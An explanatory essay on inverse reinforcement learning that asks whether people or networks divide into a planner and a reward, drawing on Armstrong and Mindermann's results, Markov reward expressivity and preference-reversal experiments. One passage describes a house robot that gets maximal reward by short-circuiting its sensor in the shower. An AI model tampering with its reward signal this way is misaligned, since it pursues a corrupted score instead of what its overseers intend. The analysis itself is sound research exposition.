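# Do humans and neural networks really divide into a planner and a reward?

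## What does it mean to split an agent into a planner and a reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a programmer supplies a reward, which is a number that scores the agent's actions, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Economists have long worked on a closely related problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and state their shared premise that people act to maximise an expected reward, given what they believe about the consequences of their actions.

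That premise is false of people, who procrastinate, forget things and misjudge risks in regular ways. Without it, a researcher has to learn both what a person wants and how that person gets from wanting to doing, errors included. Researchers call this second part the planner. Much of the work on learning what people want assumes that a person consists of a planner and a reward. Whether people, or trained neural networks, really have these two parts is still a question, and the answer matters for building machines that try to serve what people want.

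### Why look for a reward

Copying an agent's behaviour would be easier than splitting the agent into a planner and a reward. Imitation learning records which action an expert takes in each situation and reproduces the pattern, without assuming anything about the expert's goals. But *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) explains that a model of behaviour on one fixed task, with no account of the intent behind it, does not transfer to new environments.

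Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Rawat and Rust describe a case from tax policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied little, so a statistical summary of past purchases is a poor guide to what Danes would do if the tax fell. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated what car owners want and then computed how they would buy and trade cars at other tax rates. The approach also works at scale. Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred a 360-million-parameter preference function over routes from 110 million Google Maps trips, and recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

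A copy also repeats the expert's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that a reward is preferable when the machine must outperform the humans it learns from. If the machine only has to match the expert, finding the right reward may not matter much. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, though it may never recover that reward. A wrong reward becomes dangerous when a machine pursues it harder than the person did, or in situations the person never faced.

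### Policy, reward function, planner

Armstrong and Mindermann set the problem up as follows. The world has a set of states, and in each state the agent can take one of a finite number of actions, which lead to new states with certain probabilities. A policy, written π, is the full rule of what the agent does in each situation. A reward function, R, gives each state and action a number between −1 and 1 for how much the agent wants it. A planner, p, is a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy. When the policy that comes out is the one the agent actually follows, so that

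p(R) = π,

the pair (p, R) is a decomposition of the policy.

The planner is defined for any reward function, so it describes how a person would act if they had quite different wants, as well as how they pursue the wants they have. It therefore contains all of the person's rationality and biases. For each reward function, a perfectly rational planner returns the policy that earns the most reward, while a procrastinating planner returns a policy that puts off the unpleasant parts.

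Suppose that a person, offered chocolate or salad, always takes the chocolate. Here are four decompositions of that small policy.

| Planner | Reward for chocolate | Reward for salad | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Chocolate |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Salad |
| Indifferent: returns "take the chocolate" for every reward function | 0 | 0 | Nothing in particular |
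| Weak-willed: takes the option with the highest reward, unless something sweet is within reach | 0 | 1 | Salad |

All four pairs fit the observed choice perfectly. Most people would find the rational chocolate lover and the weak-willed salad lover plausible and dismiss the other two, but the choice itself gives no reason to do so. In physics this would hardly matter. As *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, two theories that make identical predictions are interchangeable for anyone who only wants predictions. But a friend stocking this person's fridge needs to know what the person wants, and the right groceries depend on which pair is correct.

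Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the person's whole policy, meaning what they would do in every situation, so watching for longer wouldn't settle which split is right. Perhaps the person orders salad in company and locks the chocolate away on Sunday nights. That looks very much like weak will, but a rational planner still fits, with a reward function that favours chocolate when alone, salad in company and locked cupboards on Sundays.

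### An older ambiguity and a newer one

Specialists knew well before this that behaviour does not determine a unique reward. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which action is best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result for an agent whose planner and surroundings the observer already knows: behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential", a quantity attached to each state. Roughly, one can add a bonus for arriving in a state and subtract it on departure without changing the agent's behaviour.

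Armstrong and Mindermann regard this older ambiguity as manageable. Rescaling a reward does not change how the agent ranks outcomes, and an observer can resolve the rest by seeing optimal behaviour across a wide enough range of environments. Not knowing the planner is a worse problem, because watching the agent in more environments may not solve it.

A wrong model of the planner can lead to bad inferences about the reward. Many methods assume "noisy rationality", on which people usually choose the better option and err at random, less often as the stakes rise. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in simulations that treating a systematically biased person this way can be worse than keeping one's initial guess about the reward. They also found that a biased person can reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational person would, if the observer models the biases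 correctly. When the direction of the errors is known, each error is evidence about the reward. The observer therefore needs a way to get a correct model of the biases.

### Every reward fits some planner

An agent's policy alone does not determine how to split the agent into a planner and a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward function it is given. So a person who always takes the chocolate might want salad, world peace, or as much misery as possible, and for each of these wants there is a planner that would choose the chocolate.

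The theorem has a probabilistic form. To judge how likely a reward function is given the behaviour, one has to know how likely that reward function was to produce the behaviour, and this requires a prior probability for each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is".

The result alone is not very alarming. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, yet scientists often pick the right one because they prefer simple curves. The obvious remedy is to prefer simple decompositions too.

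### Why simplicity does not help

The formal measure of simplicity here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. The argument that it fails rests on three degenerate decompositions, pairs that fit the policy perfectly and say nothing useful about what the agent wants:

- The indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere.
- A greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that pays 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.
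- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that same reward function.

In a single choice between chocolate and salad, the greedy pair looks like an ordinary taste for chocolate. Over a whole life it proves empty, because the person gets the highest reward for everything they do, whether that is eating the chocolate, locking it away or losing the key. Nothing the person does counts as a mistake under the greedy pair or the indifferent one, while everything does under the anti-greedy pair.

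The proof that these pairs are simple has three steps. First, applying any decomposition's planner to its reward function gives the policy, so no decomposition can have a program much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Second, given a program for the policy, each degenerate pair needs only a few more lines. The indifferent planner, for instance, is "ignore the input and run the policy". Third, running the simplest decomposition gives the policy, so adding those few lines to its program produces a degenerate pair that is longer than the simplest pair by at most a small constant.

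How small the constant is depends on the programming language. One could design a perverse language in which the sensible decomposition is the single character "0" and every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which the wrapping operations take little code, but they leave to intuition how little is enough. In the reports that NIPS (2018) published, a reviewer of the submitted version asked for upper limits on the constant, because a large one would make "among the simplest" a weak claim. The objection is mathematically fair, though in most ordinary languages the wrapping is a loop and a comparison.

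The razor still fails if we count running time as well as length. The indifferent pair takes about as long to run as the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the other two can be nearly as fast if the planner can read the reward function's source code. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex does not help either, because one can divide the possible situations into two groups and use the indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other.

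The negation result is simpler still, and I think more troubling.

For any planner p, define its negative, −p, as the planner that does with a reward function what p would do with the opposite one. If p and R fit the policy, then −p and −R fit it too, because the two reversals cancel. Reversing both turns the weak-willed salad lover into someone who loathes salad, steers towards whatever they loathe, and gets distracted by sweets. This description adds only two minus signs to the original. The standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of program, so a few extra bits cannot make the reversed hypothesis negligible relative to the original. Whatever the sensible decomposition turns out to be, its exact opposite is always about as simple.

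### What the authors argue and do not prove

So far we know only that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. To conclude that a preference for simplicity would mislead an observer, we also need the reasonable pair to be clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann propose this as Conjecture 9 and support it with informal arguments. By "reasonable" they mean compatible with human judgements about rationality, and they remark that anyone who could formalise that notion would probably have solved the problem already.

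They first argue that a sensible pair has to specify the strength of every bias in every situation, including how much an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate and why the effect is smaller for wine. They add that much of this detail seems to be missing from the policy. Judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, between individuals and within one individual from day to day, so choosing a particular pair means adding information about whoever does the judging. Lastly, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for a very long time without finding one.

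Human behaviour is itself enormously complex, so the complexity of the sensible pair matters only in comparison with the shortest program for the behaviour. If people did work by running a planner on a stored reward, that pair might be the shortest program, and the degenerate pairs, which wrap it, would be slightly longer. The variation in human judgement does not exclude this, since people can disagree about something that has a definite answer. The NIPS reviewer who had asked about the constant also called the complexity assumption strong and unjustified in the submitted version, though the authors' reply persuaded that reviewer to raise the score. Even if the conjecture fails, the razor helps little, because the sensible pair would be only a few bits shorter than its own negative, and a different programming language could reverse the order.

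### How badly a helper could do

Suppose a machine has to act for the person anyway. Its regret is how much worse it does, by the person's true reward function, than the best possible policy would have done. Armstrong and Mindermann adopt a bound on this regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function it cannot rule out under which its regret is at least half the greatest regret that any policy could incur.

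The half can be derived from the fridge example. Suppose the right food is worth 1 and the wrong food 0. A helper who always brings chocolate has a regret of 0 if the person wants chocolate and 1 if the person wants salad. A helper who tosses a coin has an expected regret of one half in both cases. No other strategy has a better worst case, because changing the odds lowers the expected regret in one case and raises it in the other.

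Everitt and colleagues prove the general version by pairing each reward function with its reverse. Their agent receives a reward signal that may be corrupt. For example, a house robot might get the maximum reward reading in the shower because standing there short-circuits its sensor. If any corruption is possible, the robot cannot rule out that standing in the shower is truly good and that the reward for baking cakes is false. Whatever the robot does, its total rewards under a function and its reverse add up to a fixed sum, so doing well under one means doing badly under the other. An unknown planner obscures the reward from an observer just as unknown corruption does. The bound does not predict that a given helper will do badly, but it shows that behaviour alone cannot guarantee that the helper avoids the worst case.

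### Normative assumptions

People can tell what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that if behaviour and simplicity aren't enough to work this out, people must also be using what the paper calls normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what counts as wanting something or as making a mistake, and they can't be learned from observing behaviour. One example is that people generally do better than chance at getting what they want, which is enough to rule out the anti-rational salad lover.

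People disagree about how many such assumptions an observer needs. In a comment on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a plainer account of the same result, a reader describes picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich with it. The commenter argues that this one observation is enough to rule out the reward functions under which a person would rather have been stabbed, and that a few more tests like it should leave mostly harmless candidates. Armstrong replies that vast numbers of wrong reward functions would survive, many of them simpler than the right one, and that adding tests until only the right one is left amounts to writing it by hand. Neither side has shown how many tests would be enough. The paper itself presents a fairly hopeful view that minimal assumptions, together with enough data, could settle the rest.

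Looking inside the agent may help, but it requires its own assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money, or she may love him and want to flatter him by losing, and in this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. A program that computes her chance of winning from the cards suggests that she wants money, while one that computes it from Bob's manner, and calls when the chance looks poor, suggests that she wants to lose. Both interpretations assume that the variables in her program mean what their names suggest, but brains have no named variables.

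Armstrong gives a simpler example, in which the observer knows the agent's entire algorithm. The agent presses one button over and over. An outsider can press a third button to move the agent to a second button, and press it again to move the agent back. One can describe the agent as wanting to press the first button and suffering interference, as having wanted the second all along and now being free to press it, or as having its preferences changed by the outsider. A commenter objects that if nobody built the agent out of a planner and a reward, then no decomposition of it is true, though some are more useful than others.

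That objection does not undermine the proofs, because they concern only which functions fit a policy. It is a bigger problem for the worry that Armstrong and Mindermann draw from the proofs, that an observer "cannot distinguish between the true decomposition and others", because this worry depends on the person having a true planner and a true reward.

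## When is a split a fact about the agent and not a redescription?

By Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, every policy can be decomposed into planner-reward pairs, so some pairs always fit human behaviour. Someone who claims that humans do not divide into a planner and a reward must therefore mean that nothing beyond the fit to behaviour picks out one pair as the right one.

### Descriptions, mechanisms and what is good for someone

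Two navigation programs could give the same route between any two addresses but find it differently. The first has a table of weights for distance, tolls and traffic, and searches for the route with the lowest weighted total. The second looks up the route in a list copied from the first program's output. Because the two programs have the same policy, any split into a planner and a reward that fits one also fits the other.

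Saying that an agent divides into a planner and a reward could mean only that the agent behaves as if it had these parts. This is true of both programs and of almost anything else. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which perfectly maximises a utility function that rates those twitches above everything else. An as-if description can still be very useful for predicting behaviour, but it carries no information about what is inside the agent.

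The statement could also be a mechanistic claim that the agent contains one part that stores what it wants and another that turns those wants into action. This is true of the first program but not the second.

The claim that a split is a fact about the agent could also be normative. It would then mean that the reward function in one planner-reward pair describes what is good for the agent, so a helper ought to serve it. Nothing is good or bad for a navigation program, even if its code divides neatly into a planner and a reward. A person whose brain contains no store of wants might still be better off healthy than sick, though this leaves open whether such a person has values to be found.

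The three claims need different evidence. An economist whose model predicts car purchases has supported the descriptive claim about car buyers but has shown very little about their brains or welfare.

### Changing the reward and keeping the planner

The mechanistic claim can be tested because a planner is defined for every reward function. If p really is the agent's planner and R its reward function, the two should be separable, meaning that R can change to R′ while p stays the same, and the agent's policy then becomes p(R′).

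The first navigation program has such a split. If a programmer sets the cost of tolls to zero and leaves the search procedure alone, anyone who knows the procedure can predict the new routes. The second program has no entry for tolls, so the programmer would have to rewrite the affected routes one at a time.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat something close to this as the distinguishing feature of a goal. For them, a goal combines with what the agent knows about the world to guide its behaviour, so new knowledge should change the behaviour in a sensible way. Later sections discuss two applications of this idea, experiments that devalue a reward to see whether an animal stops working for it and attempts to retarget a trained network by editing one component.

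The four decompositions of the chocolate eater, which agree about the original choice, disagree about what would happen if the person's wants changed.

| Planner | Choice if the rewards become chocolate −1, salad 0 | Choice if the rewards become chocolate 1, salad 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Salad | Chocolate |
| Anti-rational | Chocolate | Salad |
| Indifferent | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Weak-willed | Chocolate | Chocolate |

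The two changes separate the rational planner from the anti-rational one, and both from the other two. An experimenter could tell the weak-willed planner from the indifferent one by keeping sweets out of reach and changing how much the person wants soup compared with salad. Only the weak-willed planner would then order differently.

However, separability tests cannot distinguish a planner p and reward R from the negated pair, −p and −R, because −p applied to −R′ gives the same policy as p applied to R′. For example, the first navigation program stores numbers and picks the route with the smallest total. A programmer would call the numbers costs and the search rational, but one could also call them rewards and the search anti-rational, and every edit would have the same effect under both descriptions. The table above distinguishes the rational planner from the anti-rational one only because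 the experimenter is assumed to know that the first change made chocolate less wanted. A successful separability test therefore shows that there are two parts, but not whether a higher stored number means more wanting or less.

### A changed situation is only more policy

It is also hard to know whether the reward changed. Suppose the person gets food poisoning from a bar of chocolate and takes the salad from then on. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer learns nothing new from this, because the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including after food poisoning from chocolate. The natural explanation is that the person's wants changed and the planner did not, but an indifferent planner that returns "chocolate before the illness, salad after it" also fits perfectly, with a reward of zero throughout.

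Armstrong and Mindermann work through a more sinister case in an appendix. A machine can either leave a person alone or override them, by means that range from manipulative propaganda to coercive brain surgery. The model adds one bit to every state to record whether the override has happened. While the bit is 0, the person acts rationally on their original reward function. Once it is 1, they do whatever maximises a new reward function that the machine has chosen. Three pairs fit all of this behaviour:

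- The person is rational throughout and has a reward function that changes with the bit, so they now truly want the new things.
- The person has kept the original reward function, but the machine has taken control of their behaviour.
- The machine has taken control, and by coincidence it makes the person do exactly what their changed reward function favours.

The behaviour rules out only the pair with a rational planner and an unchanged reward function, since that pair predicts that the person would act the same with and without the override. An observer who knows exactly how the person behaves before and after the surgery still cannot tell whether the surgeon changed what the person wants or took over their actions.

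A test of separability therefore needs a way to know, independently of the resulting behaviour, that the reward changed and the planner didn't. The programmer knows this about the navigation program because she edited the cost table and left the search code alone. With an animal, an experimenter might assume that a large meal makes food less attractive for a while, which is a much weaker assumption than one about everything the animal wants.

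With such independent knowledge, a split can be more than a redescription. The programmer's pair predicts thousands of new routes. A defender of the indifferent pair can call the edit a change of planner, but can describe the new planner only after seeing the new routes.

### Putting the context into the state

People want different things at different times and in different company. The usual way to reconcile this with a single reward function is to add the context to the state. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state and action. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't yet had it. This reward depends on the past if the state records only current requests, but it becomes Markov if the state also records whether an earlier request is still unfilled.

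The same device works for moods and appetites. Gershman (2025) points out in *Subjective functions* that a modeller can count hunger, which seems to belong to the agent, as part of the environment. The agent then has one fixed reward function, under which food is worth more in hungry states. Gershman also notes that even agents that choose their own goals, the subject of his paper, can be described equivalently as ordinary reward maximisers with a larger state.

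In the extreme case, the state includes the agent's whole history, an option Armstrong and Mindermann mention for their own setup. No behaviour can then count against the assumption that the agent maximises a reward, because every moment is a new state and a reward function can assign 1 to whatever the agent does in it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly argues that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherent preferences, since the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

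But if the state contains the whole history, no state ever occurs twice, and the reward in one state is no guide to the reward in the next. The reward function then no longer carries over to new situations, which was the reason to look for one. The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two basic states and two actions, there are about a trillion possible histories of twenty steps.

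More modest enlargements avoid this. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) considers an agent that combines several objectives, each with its own discount rate. The combined reward depends on history, but one extra number per objective is enough to make it Markov. In the coffee case, a small machine with a few internal states can track the relevant history, and a learning agent can learn that machine from experience.

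A split into planner and reward says something about the agent only if evidence could contradict it. To make such a claim, a researcher has to restrict both the planners and the states the reward can depend on before looking at the behaviour. For example, the claim that what a person wants depends on the situation and on how hungry they are could turn out to be false. If what they want can depend on everything that has ever happened to them, no behaviour could contradict the claim. Likewise, if any planner is allowed, every reward function fits the behaviour.

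Evidence other than fit can help choose between descriptions. Gershman prefers to separate goal choice from goal pursuit partly because an agent with a fixed goal can plan over far fewer states. Such an agent may also stick with a poor goal for too long, as people tend to do.

### A preference that no reward can express

If a researcher requires the planner to be optimal and the reward to be Markov on a fixed list of states, some ordinary preferences have no reward function.

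A person putting on socks moves through two states, dressing the left foot and then the right, and in each state can choose a black sock (a) or a white sock (b). The right foot always comes second, so the transitions don't depend on the action. The person doesn't care about colour but wants the socks to match, so the policies aa and bb are equally good, and ab and ba are both worse.

A Markov reward gives one amount for the left sock, f, and another for the right sock, g, and neither amount can depend on the other foot. The value V of a policy is the sum of the two, so V(ab), for example, is f(a) + g(b). Adding up the matching policies gives f(a) + g(a) + f(b) + g(b), and adding up the odd ones gives the same four terms in a different order. Hence

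V(aa) + V(bb) = V(ab) + V(ba).

If both matching policies were better than both odd ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward on these states expresses the wish to match. If the second state also records the colour of the first sock, a Markov reward can express that wish by giving 1 for a match.

This is consistent with the result that every policy fits a rational planner. If a person who wants matching socks always wears black ones, a reward for black fits their behavior perfectly but misdescribes what they want. The error shows when someone hands them a white left sock. The reward for black predicts that they will choose a black right sock, but they choose a white one. The restriction concerns what the agent would accept or reject among policies it doesn't follow, and separability depends on the same kind of fact.

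*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves the general result. It uses the mirror image of this example, in which the agent has to choose a different action in each state. In the paper's setup, Alice has a task in mind, and Bob learns by maximising whatever reward she gives him. Alice can specify her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind of task, there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward can express what Alice wants. In the two-state example, this remains true even if the transitions or the discount rate change.

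Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a reward existed for each set. In nearly all conditions some sets had none, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the tasks were random and the environments small, the shares don't estimate how many human preferences no reward function can capture. A linear program can efficiently check whether a set has a reward, either finding a suitable one or showing that none exists.

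Another of their theorems shows that, for some tasks, a reward can express the task in each of several environments taken separately, but no single reward can express it in all of them. An observer could therefore infer a good reward function for every environment and still not have one that works across them.

### What a preference must be like to have a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. They begin with preferences over histories, and over gambles between histories. Such preferences have a Markov reward if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

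- Completeness: of any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who likes salad at least as much as soup, and soup at least as much as bread, likes salad at least as much as bread.
- Independence: someone who prefers salad to soup also prefers a coin toss between salad and chocolate to the same toss between soup and chocolate.
- Continuity: if soup ranks between salad and chocolate, some gamble between salad and chocolate is exactly as good as soup.
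- Temporal γ-indifference: placing the same first step before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step.

The first four are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that anyone who satisfies them ranks all gambles by the expected value of some utility function u. These four axioms already guarantee a kind of reward. After a history h, the reward for a further step t can be the utility it adds, u(h followed by t) − u(h). But this reward depends on the entire history, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

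The fifth axiom removes the dependence on the past. With it, the utility of a step t followed by a history h takes the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where r(t) is an ordinary Markov reward. The sock wearer breaks this axiom. After a black left sock, a black right sock is better than a white one. Since γ cannot be negative, a black right sock must then also be better than a white one when considered on its own. After a white left sock, the same reasoning gives the opposite answer.

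A dislike of risk can also break it. Imagine someone who first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses between 0 and 1, and strongly prefers a predictable total. They will choose 1 after receiving 0, and 0 after receiving 1, so their best choice depends on the first result. Including that result in the state fixes the problem here too.

Using several rewards at once also avoids the limit. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that some collection of Markov rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Two are enough for the socks. The first is 1 for a black left sock and −1 for a black right sock, the second is its negative, and a policy is acceptable if neither total falls below zero. Matching pairs score zero on both, while each odd pair scores below zero on one. But tossing a coin to choose between the two odd pairs also averages zero on both,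 so that policy is acceptable even though it always produces odd socks. This violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues observe that the extra expressive power of several rewards always means giving up at least one of the axioms.

Decades of experiments show that people depart from the von Neumann and Morgenstern model. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that results from pursuing it, and that their theorem assumes people can express their goals rationally. This reply protects the theorem, but only by attributing every inconsistency to the planner. Suppose that someone prefers salad to soup, soup to bread and bread to salad. The theorem gives no reason to conclude that they have a consistent reward function and make mistakes, rather than that they have no consistent preferences for a reward function to represent.

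### Reward as notation

If preferences come first, a reward function may be only a way of writing them down. Abel and Ho develop this view by comparing reward functions to sentences. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in syntax but have the same meaning. They argue that the meaning of a reward function is likewise the ranking of policies it produces, since rewards add up to values and values determine the ranking. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and two reward functions that produce the same ranking express the same goal.

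Their view makes sense of the older ambiguity, in which rescaling a reward function or adding potentials leaves the best behaviour unchanged. One of their examples is a runner who has a long-term goal of finishing a marathon in under four hours and adds a daily goal of beating yesterday's time. On its own, the daily goal would favour alternating between getting slower and getting faster, since every recovery counts as an improvement. If the runner also dislikes getting slower as much as they like getting faster by the same amount, the best behaviour is the same as for the original goal. Asking which of the two reward functions the runner really has would be like asking which of the two sentences about Rex is true.

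The choice of notation can still affect how the agent plans. Someone who wants to eat out less could instead aim to cook at home more. The two goals mean nearly the same thing, but Abel and Ho suggest that the second is easier to plan with, because it is easier to start from one dish than from all the restaurants to avoid. So on this view, the mechanistic claim can still be true or false, depending on whether the agent stores its preferences as a reward or in some other form, such as a list of rules.

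The comparison does not remove Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A reward function and its negative rank policies in opposite orders, so they differ in meaning and not just in form. They fit the same behaviour only because each is paired with a different planner, so an observer who hasn't fixed the planner cannot tell which ranking the behaviour expresses. Abel and Ho assume that goals lead to behaviour through rationality, which in effect fixes the planner in advance, and much of the ambiguity that remains is then a matter of notation.

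### The impossibility result without a true pair

Even if no planner-reward pair is the correct one for humans, the non-uniqueness proofs still hold, because they concern only which pairs fit a policy. If anything, we would expect non-uniqueness in an agent that doesn't have a planner and a reward as separate parts.

An observer cannot miss the true reward, because there isn't one. Armstrong and Mindermann, by contrast, begin with a human who has a reward function and "presumably attempts to maximise it", and they ask the observer to find a good decomposition. Without a privileged pair, an observer who settles on the salad lover and one who settles on the chocolate lover have chosen different descriptions, and neither has discovered anything the other missed. They can still be wrong about other things, such as what the person would do after a change inside the brain.

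The regret bound is an intermediate case. It remains true, but it is about a whole set of reward functions, and it gives a reason to worry about harm only if a function in that set measures how well things go for the person. If none does, high regret under one function is no more worrying than zero regret under another. Another standard of harm, such as what the person would object to, could restore the reason to worry, but it would have to come from outside the decomposition.

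In the original argument, normative assumptions help an observer find the agent's true planner and reward. If there is no true pair, they instead help the observer choose which pair to use, and there may be no fact that settles a disagreement between two people with different assumptions.

This matters most when a person is overridden. Armstrong and Mindermann define an override, relative to a given planner-reward pair, as an action that puts someone in a situation where their own behaviour earns high regret. They admit that the definition has no natural zero point, so failing to make an imperfect person perfectly rational also counts as an override. If one pair were privileged, there would still be a fact about whether the person after the surgery is pursuing new wants or acting against old ones. Otherwise, the verdict depends on which reward function an observer picks. The patient's new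 behaviour can earn high regret under the original reward function, which makes the surgery an override, but it earns none under the changed one, so the surgery does not count. Anyone who says the surgeon wronged the patient needs a reason that does not depend on choosing between the two reward functions.

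## Do people choose as though they had one stable set of preferences?

An experimenter can test whether a person has one stable set of preferences by asking about the same options in two different ways. If the person has a single ranking of the options and acts on it competently, the answers should agree. Since the early 1970s, psychologists and economists have collected many cases in which the answers differ.

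These cases bear on three claims that are easily confused. The first is that preferences are stable, so that a person ranks things the same way next week as today. The second is that preferences are independent of context, so that the ranking does not change with the wording of the question or the other options available. The third is that the person has a ranking before anyone asks. An experiment can provide evidence against one of these claims without providing evidence against the other two.

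### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The best-known cases involve gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the first bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The second gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The psychologists called the safer kind a P bet, for its probability of winning, and the riskier kind a $ bet, for its prize. Their earlier work suggested that people attend mostly to probabilities when they choose between bets and mostly to prizes when they name a price. If so, someone might choose the P bet and still put a higher price on the $ bet.

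In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They had chosen the P bet about half the time, but 127 students priced the $ bet higher in every pair in which they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. Indifference does not explain the pattern, because the students reported preferences as strong for the choices they later reversed as for the others.

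No money was at stake in that experiment, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another in which 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. Each student made every choice three times and was reminded of the earlier answers before the last one. When a student named a selling price for a bet, the experimenter drew a random counteroffer and bought the bet for that amount if it was at least as high as the price. Otherwise the student played the bet. This procedure rewarded honest prices, because asking too much could lose a student a good sale and asking too little could mean selling too cheaply. Even so, six of the 14 reversed in every pair where they could have, and five more did so sometimes.

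In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including with bets that lose money on average. Economists took up the question after Grether and Plott (1979) repeated the experiment with several changes of method in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. According to Collins and James (2015), the reversals still occurred with those changes.

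### Could it be carelessness?

Perhaps people do have one ranking and sometimes misreport it. Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what answers people would give if this were so. The answers in the first experiment divide up as follows.

| | Priced the P bet higher | Priced the $ bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet | a = 8.5% | b = 42.5% |
| Chose the $ bet | c = 3.1% | d = 45.9% |

Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the P bet, r the probability of a slip when choosing, and s the probability of a slip when pricing. A reversal then requires exactly one slip. Working out the four cells gives

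ad − bc = p(1 − p)(1 − 2r)(1 − 2s)

(a + d) − (b + c) = (1 − 2r)(1 − 2s).

Dividing the first line by the second removes both error rates and leaves p(1 − p), which is about 0.29 for these figures. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is one half, so no value of p fits, whatever the error rates. If p were one half, the closest possible value, the two kinds of reversal would be equally common, but one was almost fourteen times as common as the other.

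This rules out a single ranking with independent random errors, but randomness may still play a part. Collins and James explain reversals by a combination of random choice and how people are asked.

The experiment is much stronger evidence that preferences depend on context than that they are unstable. People were fairly consistent within each way of asking. Seventy per cent of the students in the first experiment never priced a P bet above the $ bet it had been paired with. They behaved as if they had one ranking for choosing and another for pricing.

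### One reversal and three ways to explain it

Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with a student whose preferences reversed. Bet A gave an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. Bet B gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost 100. On average, A was worth 385 points and B 386. The student chose B all three times but priced A higher each time, with A at 500, 650 and then 550 points and B at 400 every time.

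If the student has a fixed way of valuing prospects, V, then the choices imply that V(B) is greater than V(A). The final prices imply that A is as good as 550 points for certain and B as good as 400. If more points are better, V(A) must then be greater than V(B), which is a contradiction. The contradiction holds however V combines prizes with probabilities, so a dislike of risk or a misjudgment of the odds can't explain it. The standard models of risky choice at the time used one function for how much an outcome matters and another for how likely it feels, and neither function could change with the question.

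One can keep a fixed reward and put the fault in the planner. Say that the student values each bet at its average payoff, and so chooses B by a whisker. When pricing, the student starts from the prize and adjusts downwards, but not far enough:

price = prize − k × (prize − value).

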